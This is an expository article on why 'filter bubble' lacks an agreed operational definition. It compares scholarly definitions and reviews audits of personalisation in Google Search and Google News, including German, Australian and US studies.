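# Filter bubbles: why there is no agreed operational definition, and how the choice of definition changes the findings

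## Where the term came from and what a measurement has to settle

In the loosest sense, a filter bubble is the part of the online world that reaches a person after software has selected what seems likely to interest them. The name comes from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, an American activist who had worked for the online campaigning group MoveOn since 2001. Journalists, politicians and researchers in several disciplines took up the term and have argued ever since about whether filter bubbles exist, though much of the disagreement is about what would count as one.

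Pariser dates the start of the problem to 4 December 2009, when Google announced that it would personalise search for everyone, meaning that it would use data about people to show them different results. Google would use 57 signals, including a person's location, browser and earlier searches, to guess which pages they would click, even if they had not logged in. In the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women living in the Northeast of the United States. One got investment information about the company and the other got news. One first page had links about the spill, while the other had nothing about it except an advertisement from BP. Google returned about 180 million results for one friend and 139 million for the other. Pariser reasoned that if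 two such similar people got such different results, the results for an elderly Republican in Texas would differ even more.

This is thin evidence, since it covers only two people searching for one term on one occasion. Pariser does not report whether either friend would have got the same page again an hour later, so chance or timing may account for some of the difference. The friend who got the investment pages was not a stockbroker and had no idea why Google had sent them to her. The anecdote therefore illustrates a difference between two people's results, but does not show that either of them received a page that suited her.

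A second story in the same chapter describes a different problem, which is that one person's feed fitted him too well. Pariser had gone out of his way to befriend conservatives on Facebook, but one day he noticed that their links had stopped appearing in his feed. His explanation was that Facebook's software had dropped them because he clicked more often on links from progressive friends.

Pariser's definition covers both cases, which is part of the difficulty with it. He describes "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and what similar people like. Together they create "a unique universe of information for each of us", which he calls the filter bubble. In The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview from the day the book came out, he called it a "personal universe of information" that filters build. He thought three things about it were new. Each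 person is alone in the bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because Google does not tell people who it thinks they are. And nobody chooses to enter it the way a viewer chooses Fox News. None of the three concerns how narrow the selection is, so a person's universe could be unique, invisible and unchosen and still be very wide.

The idea had forerunners. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described the "Daily Me", a newspaper tailored to a single reader (the passage is in Elon University's archive of internet predictions). In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein feared that people who could filter out everything unwelcome would hear only louder echoes of their own opinions. The term "echo chamber" goes back to his work of that year.

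### Several worries under one name

Most of the book is about harm, and Pariser describes several kinds. He warns that personalised filters, left alone, serve up "a kind of invisible autopropaganda" in which people meet their own ideas again and again. He also warns of fewer chance discoveries. An online bookshop that has classed someone as a cookery enthusiast is unlikely to show that person books on metallurgy, though the nonstick pan came from combining cooking and physics. He warns that filters strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what supports one's existing views, because people click on agreeable material. And he expects attention-grabbing stories to crowd out important ones, since it is easier to press "Like" on a friend's marathon than on a headline about a month of killing in Darfur. Underlying these warnings is his fear of a "you-loop", in which past clicks determine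 what a person sees next and the person gets stuck in an ever narrower version of himself or herself.

A feed can raise one of these worries without raising the others. A feed of nothing but celebrity gossip has the problem of attention-grabbing content, but it may contain no opinions to indoctrinate anyone with, and if everybody gets the same gossip, nobody is alone. A committed socialist might see only one side of politics and still regularly encounter unfamiliar subjects. Confirmation bias happens in the reader's head, so researchers cannot detect it from a record of the feed alone.

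In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues compared four of these passages and concluded that Pariser's bubble is as much about lost discovery as about propaganda or bias. They add that he says far more about the dangers of a bubble than about how one would arise. In *Filter bubble* (2019), the media scholar Axel Bruns writes that Pariser was addressing a general audience and that the concept "remains vague and founded in anecdotes". Researchers who wanted to test it had to supply their own definitions. Bruns points out that one team can therefore find clear evidence of filter bubbles and another the exact opposite because they were looking for different things.

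### How a recommender system chooses

The software at issue is a recommender system, which selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will choose. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a teaching page for developers, describes three stages. The system first narrows the full stock to a set of candidates, which on YouTube means cutting billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A second, more precise model then scores the candidates and picks about ten to show the user. The last stage adjusts the order, for instance by removing items the user has said they dislike, favouring fresh ones, or adding variety.

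The score is a guess about what the user will do. In *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that Meta updated in June 2026, the predictions include how long a user will look at a post and whether the user will like it, share it or click it away. These predictions are based mostly on the user's past behaviour: the seconds spent on each post, by topic, the posts shared over the past 180 days, and the likes given to a topic in the past 30 days. Posts with a higher predicted value go nearer the top.

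The user's response then becomes another signal. Suppose a woman likes cooking and politics equally but happens to open a few more cooking videos one week. The system raises its estimate of her interest in cooking and shows her more cooking and less politics, so she has more cooking videos to click on. This can happen without any change in her taste, and it is the mechanism behind the you-loop. The loop may not develop, because the variety stage works against it and the user can search for something else or, on Facebook, press a "Show less" button.

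Pariser gave a second reason to expect such systems to favor safe choices. In The Marginalian interview, he asked readers to compare a film that a viewer will rate four stars with one that has an even chance of five stars or one. The risky film's expected rating is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 1) = 3, so a system that ranks by expected rating will always put the safe film first and never get data on whether the viewer would have loved the other.

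### Terms that later measurements depend on

Exposure means the items a platform shows a person, and consumption means the ones the person clicks, watches or reads. Preferences are the person's interests, tastes and opinions, which researchers can't observe directly and so infer from behaviour or ask about. For example, a platform shows a man ten political posts, six from the left and four from the right, and he opens three, all from the left. His exposure is 60 per cent left-leaning and his consumption is 100 per cent, but his preferences may be anywhere from mildly to fiercely left-wing.

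In that example, the man's own choices account for the step from 60 to 100. People's tendency to choose agreeable content, with or without an algorithm, is called selective exposure. It could also explain the 60, if he chose to follow mostly left-leaning accounts, so it is hard to say how much of any one-sided feed is caused by software.

An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear one another, whereas Pariser's filter bubble contains one person. Albert and colleagues attribute echo chambers, like selective exposure, mainly to users. In ordinary speech, people now rarely distinguish the two terms. Bruns quotes Barack Obama's 2017 farewell address, which regretted that people found it safer "to retreat into our own bubbles". Obama was describing a choice, but Pariser's main point was that people do not choose their bubbles.

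A measurement also has to distinguish within-person diversity, which is how varied one person's items are, from between-person diversity, which is how much people's items differ from one another's. If one newspaper reader gets ten articles on football and another gets ten on cookery, within-person diversity is low and between-person diversity is high. If both get the same ten articles on ten subjects, it is the other way round. Both kinds are low if the two readers get the same ten football stories, and both can also be high. Pariser's complaint that each person is alone in the bubble is about between-person diversity, as is the BP anecdote, while the you-loop is about within-person diversity.

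### What an operational definition has to specify

An operational definition specifies what to observe, how to measure it, and which results count as yes or no. "Feverish" is vague until doctors agree on a thermometer, a place on the body and a threshold temperature, say 38 °C. Two doctors can then examine the same patient and reach the same answer. Defining "filter bubble" this way requires answering six questions.

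1. Where does the researcher look for the bubble? The candidates are exposure, consumption and preferences. Albert and colleagues found all three among the 40 empirical studies they analysed, and some studies used more than one.

2. In which content? Pariser applied the idea to search results, news, videos, restaurants and even possible partners on dating sites. Within any one of these a researcher can sort items by topic, by genre or by political slant. A feed that contains only bicycle repair is extremely narrow by topic and has no slant to speak of. The researcher must also decide whether to study one platform or everything a person reads and watches, since someone with a lopsided feed may still see the evening news.

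3. Measured how? Suppose two people each get ten search results and have seven in common. They share 70 per cent of each page. But there are only thirteen different links on the two pages together, and seven out of thirteen is 54 per cent. Both figures are correct measures of overlap. Neither registers the order of the links, which matters a good deal if people rarely read past the third. Measures of one person's range raise the same kind of choice: a reader with two articles on each of five topics and a reader with six on one topic and one on each of the other four have both read about five topics.

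4. Compared with what? Researchers call the situation with which they compare a recommender's output the baseline. It might be another user, the same user a year earlier, a feed in order of time, an editor's front page, or a random draw from everything available. In the BP story the baseline was the other friend. In the Facebook story it was whatever the conservative friends had posted. The choice can reverse a verdict, because a recommender may well offer less variety than a random draw and more than people find when they choose unaided.

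5. Over how long? A single search can show that two people get different results today, but it cannot show a loop. For that, a researcher has to follow the exchange through many rounds, with each response feeding into the next selection, and then has to separate the effect of the software from ordinary changes in taste and in the news.

6. How much is enough? A definition needs a threshold, or at least a statement of what kind of result would count against it.

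Pariser is least helpful on the threshold, meaning how much filtering it takes to make a bubble, because he describes bubbles in two ways. Sometimes the bubble shuts other content out, as when he says of his Facebook feed "So no conservative links for me", or complains of "parallel but separate universes". Elsewhere it is a matter of degree, with "less room" for chance encounters and a proportion of agreeable content that "goes way up". A feed in which four out of five posts agree with the reader is clearly a bubble under the second description but not under the first. Bruns argues for a strong definition. He says a mild preference for like-minded company is easy to find almost anywhere, so the term should apply only when people both seek out those who agree with them and avoid those who do not. Others accept a much lower threshold, and the definitions scholars have proposed since 2011 divide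 largely along this line.

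## Literal bubbles, focused exposure and the other definitions on offer

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) distinguishes two readings of the filter bubble, which correspond to Pariser's two ways of describing it. A literal bubble keeps out all content that does not fit a person's preferences. Under focused exposure, some of that content gets through, but most of what the person sees matches their preferences.

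### A closed bubble or a matter of degree

Suppose a left-leaning woman's feed contains 50 political posts, 45 from the left and 5 from the right. A single right-wing post is enough to refute the claim that her feed shuts out the right entirely. The claim that her feed concentrates on what she already likes is about a proportion, so a researcher has to test it by counting all 50 posts and comparing them with a baseline. If 40 per cent of her friends' political posts come from the right, the 10 per cent in her feed is a sharp concentration. If only 10 per cent do, the software has not changed the balance.

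A softer version of the literal definition says that a bubble shuts out almost everything. One stray post then no longer refutes the claim, but the researcher has to put a number on "almost", say one post in a hundred. The refutation also covers only this woman on this platform. Her case doesn't rule out that some people somewhere live in sealed bubbles, though many cases like hers would count against the claim that most people do.

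Focused exposure is too easy to confirm. Nearly any feed that responds to clicks will lean towards the user's interests, since that is its purpose. Unless researchers fix a baseline and a threshold beforehand, no plausible result would count against it. One Facebook study, which Anwar and colleagues list under focused exposure, found that the news feed reduced people's contact with opposing views. Under the literal definition, the same study would count as a refutation of filter bubbles, because the feed did not remove those views.

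Anwar and colleagues reject the literal bubble. They treat the filter bubble effect as a continuum that intensifies as people with different preferences consume increasingly different types of item, and they express it as a ratio of between-person to within-person diversity. The ratio covers only what people consume, so a varied feed would still score high if everyone picked only favourites from it. It also requires at least two people, so it cannot be calculated for a single user, however monotonous their diet.

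### Five scholarly definitions

*Should we worry about filter bubbles?* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues, 2016) defines the bubble by who selects the content. Personalisation is self-selected when people choose to encounter like-minded opinions, as when an opponent of immigration follows only news about the problems it causes. It is pre-selected when websites, advertisers or others tailor the content, often without the user's deliberate choice or knowledge. Worries about filter bubbles concern pre-selected personalisation. Self-selection can be extensive even without software. In the Netherlands during "pillarisation", Catholics supposedly read a Catholic newspaper, joined a Catholic sports club and listened to Catholic radio, though historians dispute how strict the separation was.

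To confirm a filter bubble in this sense, a researcher would hold the user's choices fixed and vary the system. Two people might follow the same accounts and type the same searches, or one person might use a site with personalisation on and then off. If the narrowness remains with personalisation off, the user or the supply of content is responsible and the claim fails. Such a test can identify the cause of the narrowness, but not how much narrowness amounts to a bubble. The Amsterdam group cites an estimate that 11 per cent of Google searches differ because of personalisation, but adds that nobody can say whether this is high because there is no benchmark.

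Self-selection and pre-selection are hard to separate on Facebook. Users choose their friends, and those who open Facebook because it sorts the feed have also chosen to have content selected for them. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also ask whether algorithms merely anticipate what readers would have picked themselves. If they do, the two would produce the same feed and differ only in who is responsible for it.

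Bruns offers a minimal definition that doesn't involve software. A filter bubble forms when members of a group prefer to talk among themselves and exclude outsiders, for instance in Facebook comments or Twitter mentions. He defines an echo chamber the same way, but by connections such as friending and following instead of communication. A researcher can test for a bubble by recording who addresses whom. Members talking almost entirely among themselves would confirm it, and frequent exchanges with outsiders would refute it. People who only read count neither for nor against a bubble, and neither of the friends who searched for "BP" would count as being in one. Bruns proposes this definition for the debate about social media, but elsewhere in the same article he uses Pariser's algorithmic sense, as when he concludes that there is little sign of filter bubbles in search results.

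The result depends on which acts count as communication. *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (Dahlgren, 2021) describes a study of political Twitter by Conover and colleagues. Their map of who retweeted whom showed two camps with barely any contact, but their map of who was talking to whom showed that people met the other side regularly. Bruns's own evidence has a similar gap. He cites maps of follower connections on Australian and Norwegian Twitter, which contain few real breaks, and concludes that such networks could not support filter bubbles. But by his own distinction, following relates to echo chambers. The maps show that people could easily have talked across groups, not that they did.

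In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2018) defines an epistemic bubble as a network with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission", and a filter bubble as the kind that technology produces. Nguyen imagines a social network of only intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Its members would hear about every development in opera and avant-garde art, but might miss what was happening in rap, or the fact that their country was sliding into fascism. Such a bubble can form without anyone being untrustworthy or meaning to leave anything out. Nguyen adds that people in a bubble overrate the agreement they find there. If someone trusts certain people because they favour the Paleo diet, the fact that they all recommend it is no evidence for the diet.

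To apply this definition, a researcher has to list the relevant voices and check which are absent. Astrologers, for example, presumably don't belong on the list. Researchers who disagree about what a citizen should hear about will judge the same feed differently, and no measurement will settle the disagreement, because "inadequate" is a judgement about what people need.

Nguyen's second test separates bubbles from echo chambers. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, so they dismiss contrary evidence when they meet it. People in a bubble have not heard the evidence, so exposure can "pop" the bubble. A researcher could show people the missing arguments and see whether they take them seriously. But the way people encounter an argument may also affect their response. Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022) argue that people online experience others' viewpoints as features of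 the digital environment, and that confronting contrary opinions in this form leads them to reinforce their existing beliefs. If that is right, a person could leave the test with firmer opinions without ever having been in an echo chamber.

Dahlgren, a Swedish media researcher, divides the concept in two. At the technological level, each choice a user makes affects what the algorithm recommends, and this feedback loop narrows the available content over time. At the societal level, people no longer see information that challenges them, and political polarisation grows. The technological claim can be tested by checking, for example, whether a video site's recommendations become less varied as someone follows them. The societal claim requires evidence about people's whole media diet and their politics. Dahlgren notes that one group of researchers found American polarisation rising most among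 the people least likely to use the internet, the opposite of what the societal claim would predict. The finding compares groups, however, so it does not rule out an effect on heavy users within any of them.

Dahlgren accuses participants in the debate of a "motte and bailey", the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's name for making a bold claim, retreating to a safe one when challenged, and later returning to the bold one. The bold claim here is that personalisation damages democracy, and the safe one is that two people who search for the same thing get different results. Dahlgren is right that the safe claim is true but trivial. But the technological bubble, as he has just defined it, is a feed that narrows over time. The claim that this happens is a substantial one between the other two. Not everyone accepts it, and much of the empirical research is about it.

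*From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) lists "the exclusion of the uninteresting at the expense of democracy" as Dahlgren's definition. In his article, Dahlgren uses the phrase to summarise the idea he goes on to criticise.

*What Are Filter Bubbles Really?* (Michiels, Leysen and colleagues, 2022) offers the most directly measurable definition, building on Dahlgren's technological level. It defines a technological filter bubble as a "decrease in the diversity of a user's recommendations over time". The decrease can be in any dimension of diversity, but it must result from choices by "recommendation stakeholders", meaning those who run or shape the system. For example, a reader is in a bubble if a news site recommends articles on eight topics in January and four in June, and the site's software caused the drop. A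 reader whose recommendations stay as varied in every respect, or become more varied, is not in a bubble.

This definition has some odd consequences. A feed that has offered only bicycle repair since the account opened is not a bubble, because its diversity has not decreased. Going from ten topics to nine does count as a bubble, at least on paper, because the definition has no threshold. The phrase "any dimension" is also broad, since diversity can mean the number of topics, outlets, authors, regions or political positions. If a researcher tracked ten such measures, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of falling, the probability that at least one fell would be 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. A fair test would have to name the dimension, and the size of drop that matters, before anyone looked at the data.

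The causal clause means a researcher needs some idea of what would have happened without the system, since changes in taste or in the news can also narrow recommendations. In a simulation by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), users consume increasingly similar items even without recommendations, and recommendations weaken this tendency. Aridor and colleagues call this narrowing a "natural" filter-bubble effect. Under the definition that Michiels and colleagues propose, it is not a filter bubble, because nobody who runs a recommender caused it.

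One case shows how much these proposals differ. A retired man uses a news app, never comments on anything, and watches the evening news on television. In January, 40% of the political articles the app recommends come from outlets he disagrees with. By June, the share is 10%.

People who agree on all the facts about this man could still disagree about whether he is in a filter bubble. He is not in a literal bubble, since ten such articles still arrive, but he does have focused exposure if January is the baseline. For the Amsterdam group, the answer depends on whether he asked the app for fewer of them. Bruns would find no bubble, because the man communicates with nobody. Nguyen might find none either, if the television supplies the missing voices. Dahlgren's technological definition fits him, but the societal one does not. Michiels and colleagues would call it a bubble if the app's makers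 caused the change.

### Does a real bubble need avoidance?

Bruns sets a strong threshold, requiring avoidance as well as a preference for agreement, because of the harms that believers in filter bubbles attribute to them. If filter bubbles are to explain why parts of a society no longer share a picture of reality, members and non-members must receive notably different information. A mild preference for like-minded company could not produce that difference, and it is often harmless or useful. Online groups let people with rare interests find each other and let members of vulnerable minorities support one another, and Bruns asks whether we should reclassify all such groups as filter bubbles.

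In a later chapter he questions the metaphor itself, because a soap bubble is see-through and soon bursts. The separation Pariser describes would require something "more a cocoon (or a coffin) than a bubble".

The evidence on avoidance supports Bruns fairly well. Dahlgren reports that in studies of selective exposure the average preference for supporting over challenging information has a Cohen's *d* of 0.36, or 0.46 for political information. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.36 means that a randomly drawn score for agreeable material is higher than a randomly drawn score for challenging material about 60% of the time, and 0.46 means about 63%, where 50% would mean no preference. People lean slightly towards agreement, and the motive to avoid disagreement is weaker still.

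Gentzkow and Shapiro found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit the New York Times site in the same month. Bruns attributes this to partisans monitoring what they hate.

That last finding proves less than people often assume, because a visit to a newspaper's site need not include reading an article that challenges the visitor. Stray and colleagues point to some evidence that committed conservatives who read the New York Times pick the articles closest to their own outlook. They add that a partisan may reach an article through an ally's mocking post, which affects how the article reads. Avoidance is also more common than the averages suggest. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that Bruns cites, more than a quarter of American social media users had blocked or unfriended someone because of unwanted political content. Bruns takes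 this as a sign that their networks were mixed, since otherwise they would have had nobody to block. That is fair, but those users were also doing what his threshold requires.

The argument's weak step is assuming that people will encounter other views unless they avoid them. This is plausible when the bubble is a group of people choosing whom to talk to, as in Bruns's definition, but it fails when software filters out the other views. Pariser says he had sought out conservative friends on Facebook, yet their links disappeared from his feed. If he is right about the cause, people can end up with a one-sided feed without wanting to avoid anyone.

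Dahlgren concedes that people's reluctance to avoid challenging information may be irrelevant if none reaches them, but argues that algorithms' information about people is too imperfect for them to filter that thoroughly. A click doesn't always indicate a preference, since an atheist may visit a religious website to look for counterarguments. Many recommenders also use collaborative filtering, which draws on the behaviour of many similar users and so brings other people's finds into a person's feed. These are good reasons to doubt that a feed will match a person's views perfectly, but weaker reasons to doubt that it will narrow, because a system that misclassifies the atheist's click as an interest in religion will still recommend more religious content.

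Bruns also argues that people have lives outside any one platform, where they watch television, use other apps and talk to colleagues. The Amsterdam researchers agree that hardly anyone lives in an absolute cocoon. This is a strong objection to the claim that filter bubbles cut people off from society, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommender narrows what it offers, which a platform's designers or a regulator might want to know.

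Critics can also object that so strict a definition would miss large gradual effects. If the share of opposing articles in a million people's feeds fell from 40 per cent to 10, each person would see a quarter as many. Yet by the strong standard there would be no bubbles, because nobody had avoided anything and everybody still saw some opposing articles. Averages can also hide effects. Stray and colleagues suggest that effects may be small for most people and much larger for a few, or may build up slowly through recurring themes that no single exposure reveals. If two people in a hundred moved ten points on an opinion scale and the rest did not move, the average shift would be 0.2 points, which few studies would detect. Bruns accepts that something like this may happen at the political fringes. A network analysis for the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before Germany's 2017 election found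 that followers of most parties' Facebook pages still overlapped on pages about news, entertainment and sport, but that followers of the far-right AfD largely did not.

This reply shows that a strict definition could miss an important effect, but not that the effect exists, and Stray and colleagues themselves judge that the measured effects tend to be small or to depend on context. As with focused exposure, those who want the lower bar must also say how large a shift would matter and then accept the result if the shift turns out smaller. Bruns's threshold suits the claim that societies are splitting into groups that cannot hear each other. It does not suit the you-loop, in which one person's feed gradually narrows and nobody need be avoiding anyone.

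### Why researchers have not agreed

The term "filter bubble" comes from a popular book by Pariser, which doesn't define it precisely enough to settle disagreements about its meaning. Dahlgren argues that researchers who stay close to Pariser's words may be testing a claim about the technology of 2011, while those who keep revising the idea to fit the newest data make it impossible to refute, because there is never an agreed theory to test. He chose to use Pariser's words and accepted the risk that the claim was out of date.

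The number of harms in Pariser's book is another obstacle. Dahlgren lists eleven predicted effects on individuals and asks whether a filter bubble exists when all of them occur or just one. Pariser does not say, so each researcher can pick a harm and call it the filter bubble. Albert and colleagues found this pattern when they sorted studies by whether the researchers looked for the bubble in exposure, consumption or preferences. They match the exposure studies with the definitions of Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, Michiels and colleagues and Dahlgren's technological level. They place Dahlgren's societal level and Bruns's definition nearest to the studies of preferences. The placement of Bruns is debatable, since his minimal definition concerns whom people communicate with, which is behaviour. Albert and colleagues also found that many researchers had modelled only a single exchange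 between user and system. Such studies could not detect a filter bubble as Michiels and colleagues define it, because their definition requires a change "over time".

Definitions also vary across academic disciplines, because each tends to measure what its methods can capture. Network scientists map connections and look for clusters. Survey researchers ask people what they see and whom they know. Media scholars look at a person's whole range of sources, and computer scientists often examine the output of an algorithm. Stray and colleagues give examples of the resulting measures. One team averaged the squared differences between people's opinions and those of their network neighbours, in a theoretical model. Another calculated the percentage of news sites people visited over four weeks whose slant was opposite to their own, weighted by time. A third took the average political slant of the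 videos YouTube recommended. These measures can't be converted into one another, so a large value on the first and a small value on the third would not contradict each other.

Researchers who agree to measure diversity still have to agree on what it is for. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, a 2026 dissertation, mentions several aims for a diverse news recommender, including expanding readers' view of the world, keeping them better informed and showing them events and ideas they did not know about. These aims call for different feeds. A recommender designed to inform everybody about the day's main events might give all its readers the same ten stories, whereas one designed to introduce each reader to unfamiliar ideas would have to give a sports fan and an opera lover different ones. Between-person diversity would be zero in the first case and high in the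 second, even though both recommenders would be achieving their aims.

Platforms also keep their data and algorithms largely to themselves, so outsiders work with what they can collect, while insiders have interests of their own. Dahlgren notes that Facebook's own researchers wrote an influential study of its news feed, and that the company may have a stake in the conclusion. Bruns adds that ethical and practical limits on access to private and semi-private profiles rule out large-scale network studies of them. The systems also change, often while researchers are still debating an earlier version. In 2016 Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues found no evidence to justify strong worries about filter bubbles, partly because personalisation on news sites was still in its infancy. They warned that problems for democracy could arise if the technology improved and personalised news became people's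 main source of information. Their conclusion was about conditions at the time, and people who now cite it as a general finding are applying it more broadly than it was meant to apply.

Definitions still vary, even after the one proposed by Michiels and colleagues. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes that definition with approval, as measurable and grounded in evidence, but then leaves out its clause about cause and describes filter bubbles as an interplay of recommender systems, users' own choices and their friends' activity. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (2026) introduces the Bubblemetrix Index, which measures filter bubble effects partly through how aware people are of algorithmic curation and how diverse they perceive their sources to be. Pariser thought the bubble was dangerous because people could not see it, and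 people in such a bubble might well report a healthy range of sources.

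## Google Search and Google News: do two people see different results?

Pariser's story about the two friends who searched for "BP" suggests a simple definition of a filter bubble, in which people who search for the same thing get different results. Researchers can test for this by comparing two pages of results and counting what they have in common, without deciding how narrow a page is or whether it confirms the reader's views. In the decade after Pariser's book, several teams did this for Google Search and Google News, which finds and ranks news articles. Most concluded that Google personalised very little.

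### Invented users and real ones

Some researchers use automated test accounts instead of real users. They build a different browsing history for each account, for example by having one read conservative websites for weeks while another reads liberal ones. Then all the accounts search for the same words at the same time. Because the researchers created the histories, they know how the accounts differ and can trace a difference in the results to its cause. But a few weeks of scripted browsing produce much less data than ten years of a real person's searches, so a test account may show less personalisation than a real one.

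Other studies recruit real users, who either install a browser plug-in that runs searches in the background and sends the results to the researchers, or search by hand and paste what they find into a form. These users have real histories, but the researchers can't see those histories and so can't tell which part of one produced a difference in results. The volunteers may also resemble one another. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2018) recruited partly through the German news site Spiegel Online, whose readers might get similar pages because they are similar people.

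Both designs have to allow for noise, meaning differences unrelated to who is searching. One of the German volunteers searched for the Green politician Katrin Göring-Eckardt around midnight and got three news stories above the ordinary results. Four hours later, the same search brought up no news stories. Because one person's page can change that much in a few hours, a difference between two people's pages proves little by itself. Researchers can account for this by running a neutral search for the same words at the same moment and comparing each user's page with it.

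### Counting what two lists share

Suppose two people search for the name of an oil company and get ten links each, nine of them the same. The two pages contain eleven different links between them, so their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is 9 ÷ 11, or 82 per cent.

The index counts links without regard to what they contain, so two pages with an overlap of 82 per cent may differ in an important way or a trivial one. If the only link unique to one page is the sole report of an oil spill, and the only link unique to the other is the company's careers page, one of the two people learns nothing about the spill. The overlap would also be 82 per cent if those two links were different newspapers' reports of the same spill, and then neither person would miss anything important.

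Counting shared links also ignores their order. If one person's page of ten links has an extra link at the top, and the rest move down a place with the last one dropping off, the two pages share nine links but differ at all ten positions. A researcher who compared them position by position would report no agreement.

### What the audits found

Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018), in *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, used a small number of test accounts on the German version of Google News. They distinguished explicit personalisation, where users state which subjects they want, from implicit personalisation, where the service infers their interests from what they do online. They varied one or the other and measured the diversity of the resulting content and sources. Implicit personalisation had a small effect on content diversity, and they found no other support for the filter bubble. They also found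 that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many people read.

In *What kind of news gatekeepers do we want machines to be?*, Nechushtai and Lewis (2019) got a similar result with real people. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 168 people to search Google News for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and report the first five stories on each. Participants were logged in to their own Google accounts, which should have made personalisation most likely. They searched once after a presidential debate and once in a quiet news period. In an article for the general public in The Conversation, *Google News serves conservatives and liberals similar results but favors mainstream media*, Nechushtai and Lewis reported that liberals and conservatives got virtually identical news sources. Five national organisations (the New York Times, CNN, Politico,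 the Washington Post and HuffPost) supplied 49 per cent of all the recommendations.

These readers all saw much the same thing, so they were not alone in the way Pariser feared. But the list of outlets was short, and conservatives tend to regard those five as left of centre. The diversity of sources was low between people and probably also within each person's results. If a filter bubble is defined by differences between people, this is the opposite of a bubble. A researcher concerned about missing voices, however, might worry about it more than about the BP story.

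The German project was much larger. In the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017, browser plug-ins installed by more than 1,500 volunteers searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians every four hours, if the browser was open. When two volunteers searched Google for the same politician at the same time, they shared an average of 7.2 to 8.1 of about nine links. On Google News, which usually returned twenty links, they shared 17 or 18. Google Search results for parties were less alike. Two people searching for Die Linke, the left-wing party, shared 4.7 links out of eight.

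The positions of links varied more than the selection. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019) compared pages position by position in the journal version of *What did you see?*, a later analysis of the same project. In party searches, two volunteers had different links in the top position 11 per cent of the time, in third position 56 per cent and in tenth position 89 per cent. Much of this could come from single links pushing the others down, because the links two people shared mostly appeared in the same order.

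Krafft and colleagues call the links that two people do not share the "scope for personalization". The number of these links is an upper limit on personalisation, because it also includes noise and regional differences. When they removed the pages that clearly belonged to a particular town's party branch, the average number of unshared links for the Greens fell from 3.1 to 1.0. The average barely changed for the CSU, a party that stands only in Bavaria, and Krafft and colleagues say the CSU's results need a closer look.

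The choice of search terms probably raised the overlap. A search for a politician's name mostly brings up pages that would suit anybody, such as the politician's website, Wikipedia entry and social media accounts. Alexander Gauland of the far-right AfD had no social media accounts, so news articles made up more of his results. Only 9 per cent of pairs of volunteers got the same set of links for him, compared with 45 per cent for Göring-Eckardt. Results might vary more for topics such as "refugees" or "rent control", which have no official homepage.

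The clearest division in the German data was by language and had little to do with politics. Some volunteers got results partly in another language. One in France who searched for the AfD also got French organisations with the same initials, and searches for the CSU in other languages brought up Colorado State University. These volunteers' pages were often very similar to one another, even when they lived in different countries. Krafft and colleagues produced much the same pattern by changing the search language in a Google account. They concede that such clusters "can be a sign of a filter bubble", though an unavoidable one. If the users chose the language setting themselves, this would count as self-selection under the Amsterdam group's distinction.

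In 2021 an Australian team extended the German method to more than 1,000 volunteers. *Assessing the Personalisation of Australian Google News Results* (Bruns, Obeid and colleagues, 2022) reported preliminary figures for three searches. The topic largely determined which sources appeared. A search for the Uluru Statement, an appeal by Indigenous leaders for a greater say in Australian law-making, brought up Indigenous news outlets and universities that were not prominent in a search for "COVID". The searcher's party preference mattered very little. Supporters of the conservative Coalition who searched for "COVID" got a somewhat different mix, with more from the BBC and the progressive Guardian, whereas a filter bubble would be expected to show them more conservative sources.

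### The same overlap, two verdicts

One experiment with test accounts seems to contradict all this. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022), by economists in St. Gallen and London, describes 150 automated users that ran from October 2020 to February 2021 in 25 American cities, with two Democrats, two Republicans and two non-partisans in each. Each partisan account visited three to five partisan websites a day and ran three to nine partisan searches, always clicking on the top result. None was logged in to Google, but each had a distinctive combination of browser and device settings that let websites recognise it. Every day all 150 searched for the same terms, which the researchers took from Google's lists of popular election searches.

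The average overlap between two accounts was 0.58 on the Jaccard index, and the economists concluded that results "differ substantially across users". Krafft and colleagues had concluded that their volunteers' lists overlapped enough to rule out isolated bubbles created by the algorithm. It would be natural to suppose that the German lists were much more alike, but the averages that Krafft and colleagues published can be converted, roughly, into the same index:

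| Search in Germany, 2017 | Average length of list | Average links shared | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel, Google News | 20.0 | 18.3 | 85% |
| Katrin Göring-Eckardt | 9.2 | 8.1 | 79% |
| Angela Merkel | 9.0 | 7.9 | 78% |
| Alexander Gauland | 9.1 | 7.2 | 66% |
| AfD | 9.0 | 7.0 | 63% |
| CSU | 9.0 | 5.3 | 42% |
| Die Linke | 8.0 | 4.7 | 42% |

For six of the seven parties, the German overlap was lower than the American figure of 58 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the economists counted two different New York Times articles as a match and Krafft and colleagues did not, which lowers the German figures. The two teams do not seem to have found very different amounts of overlap, but they disagreed about what the remaining differences meant.

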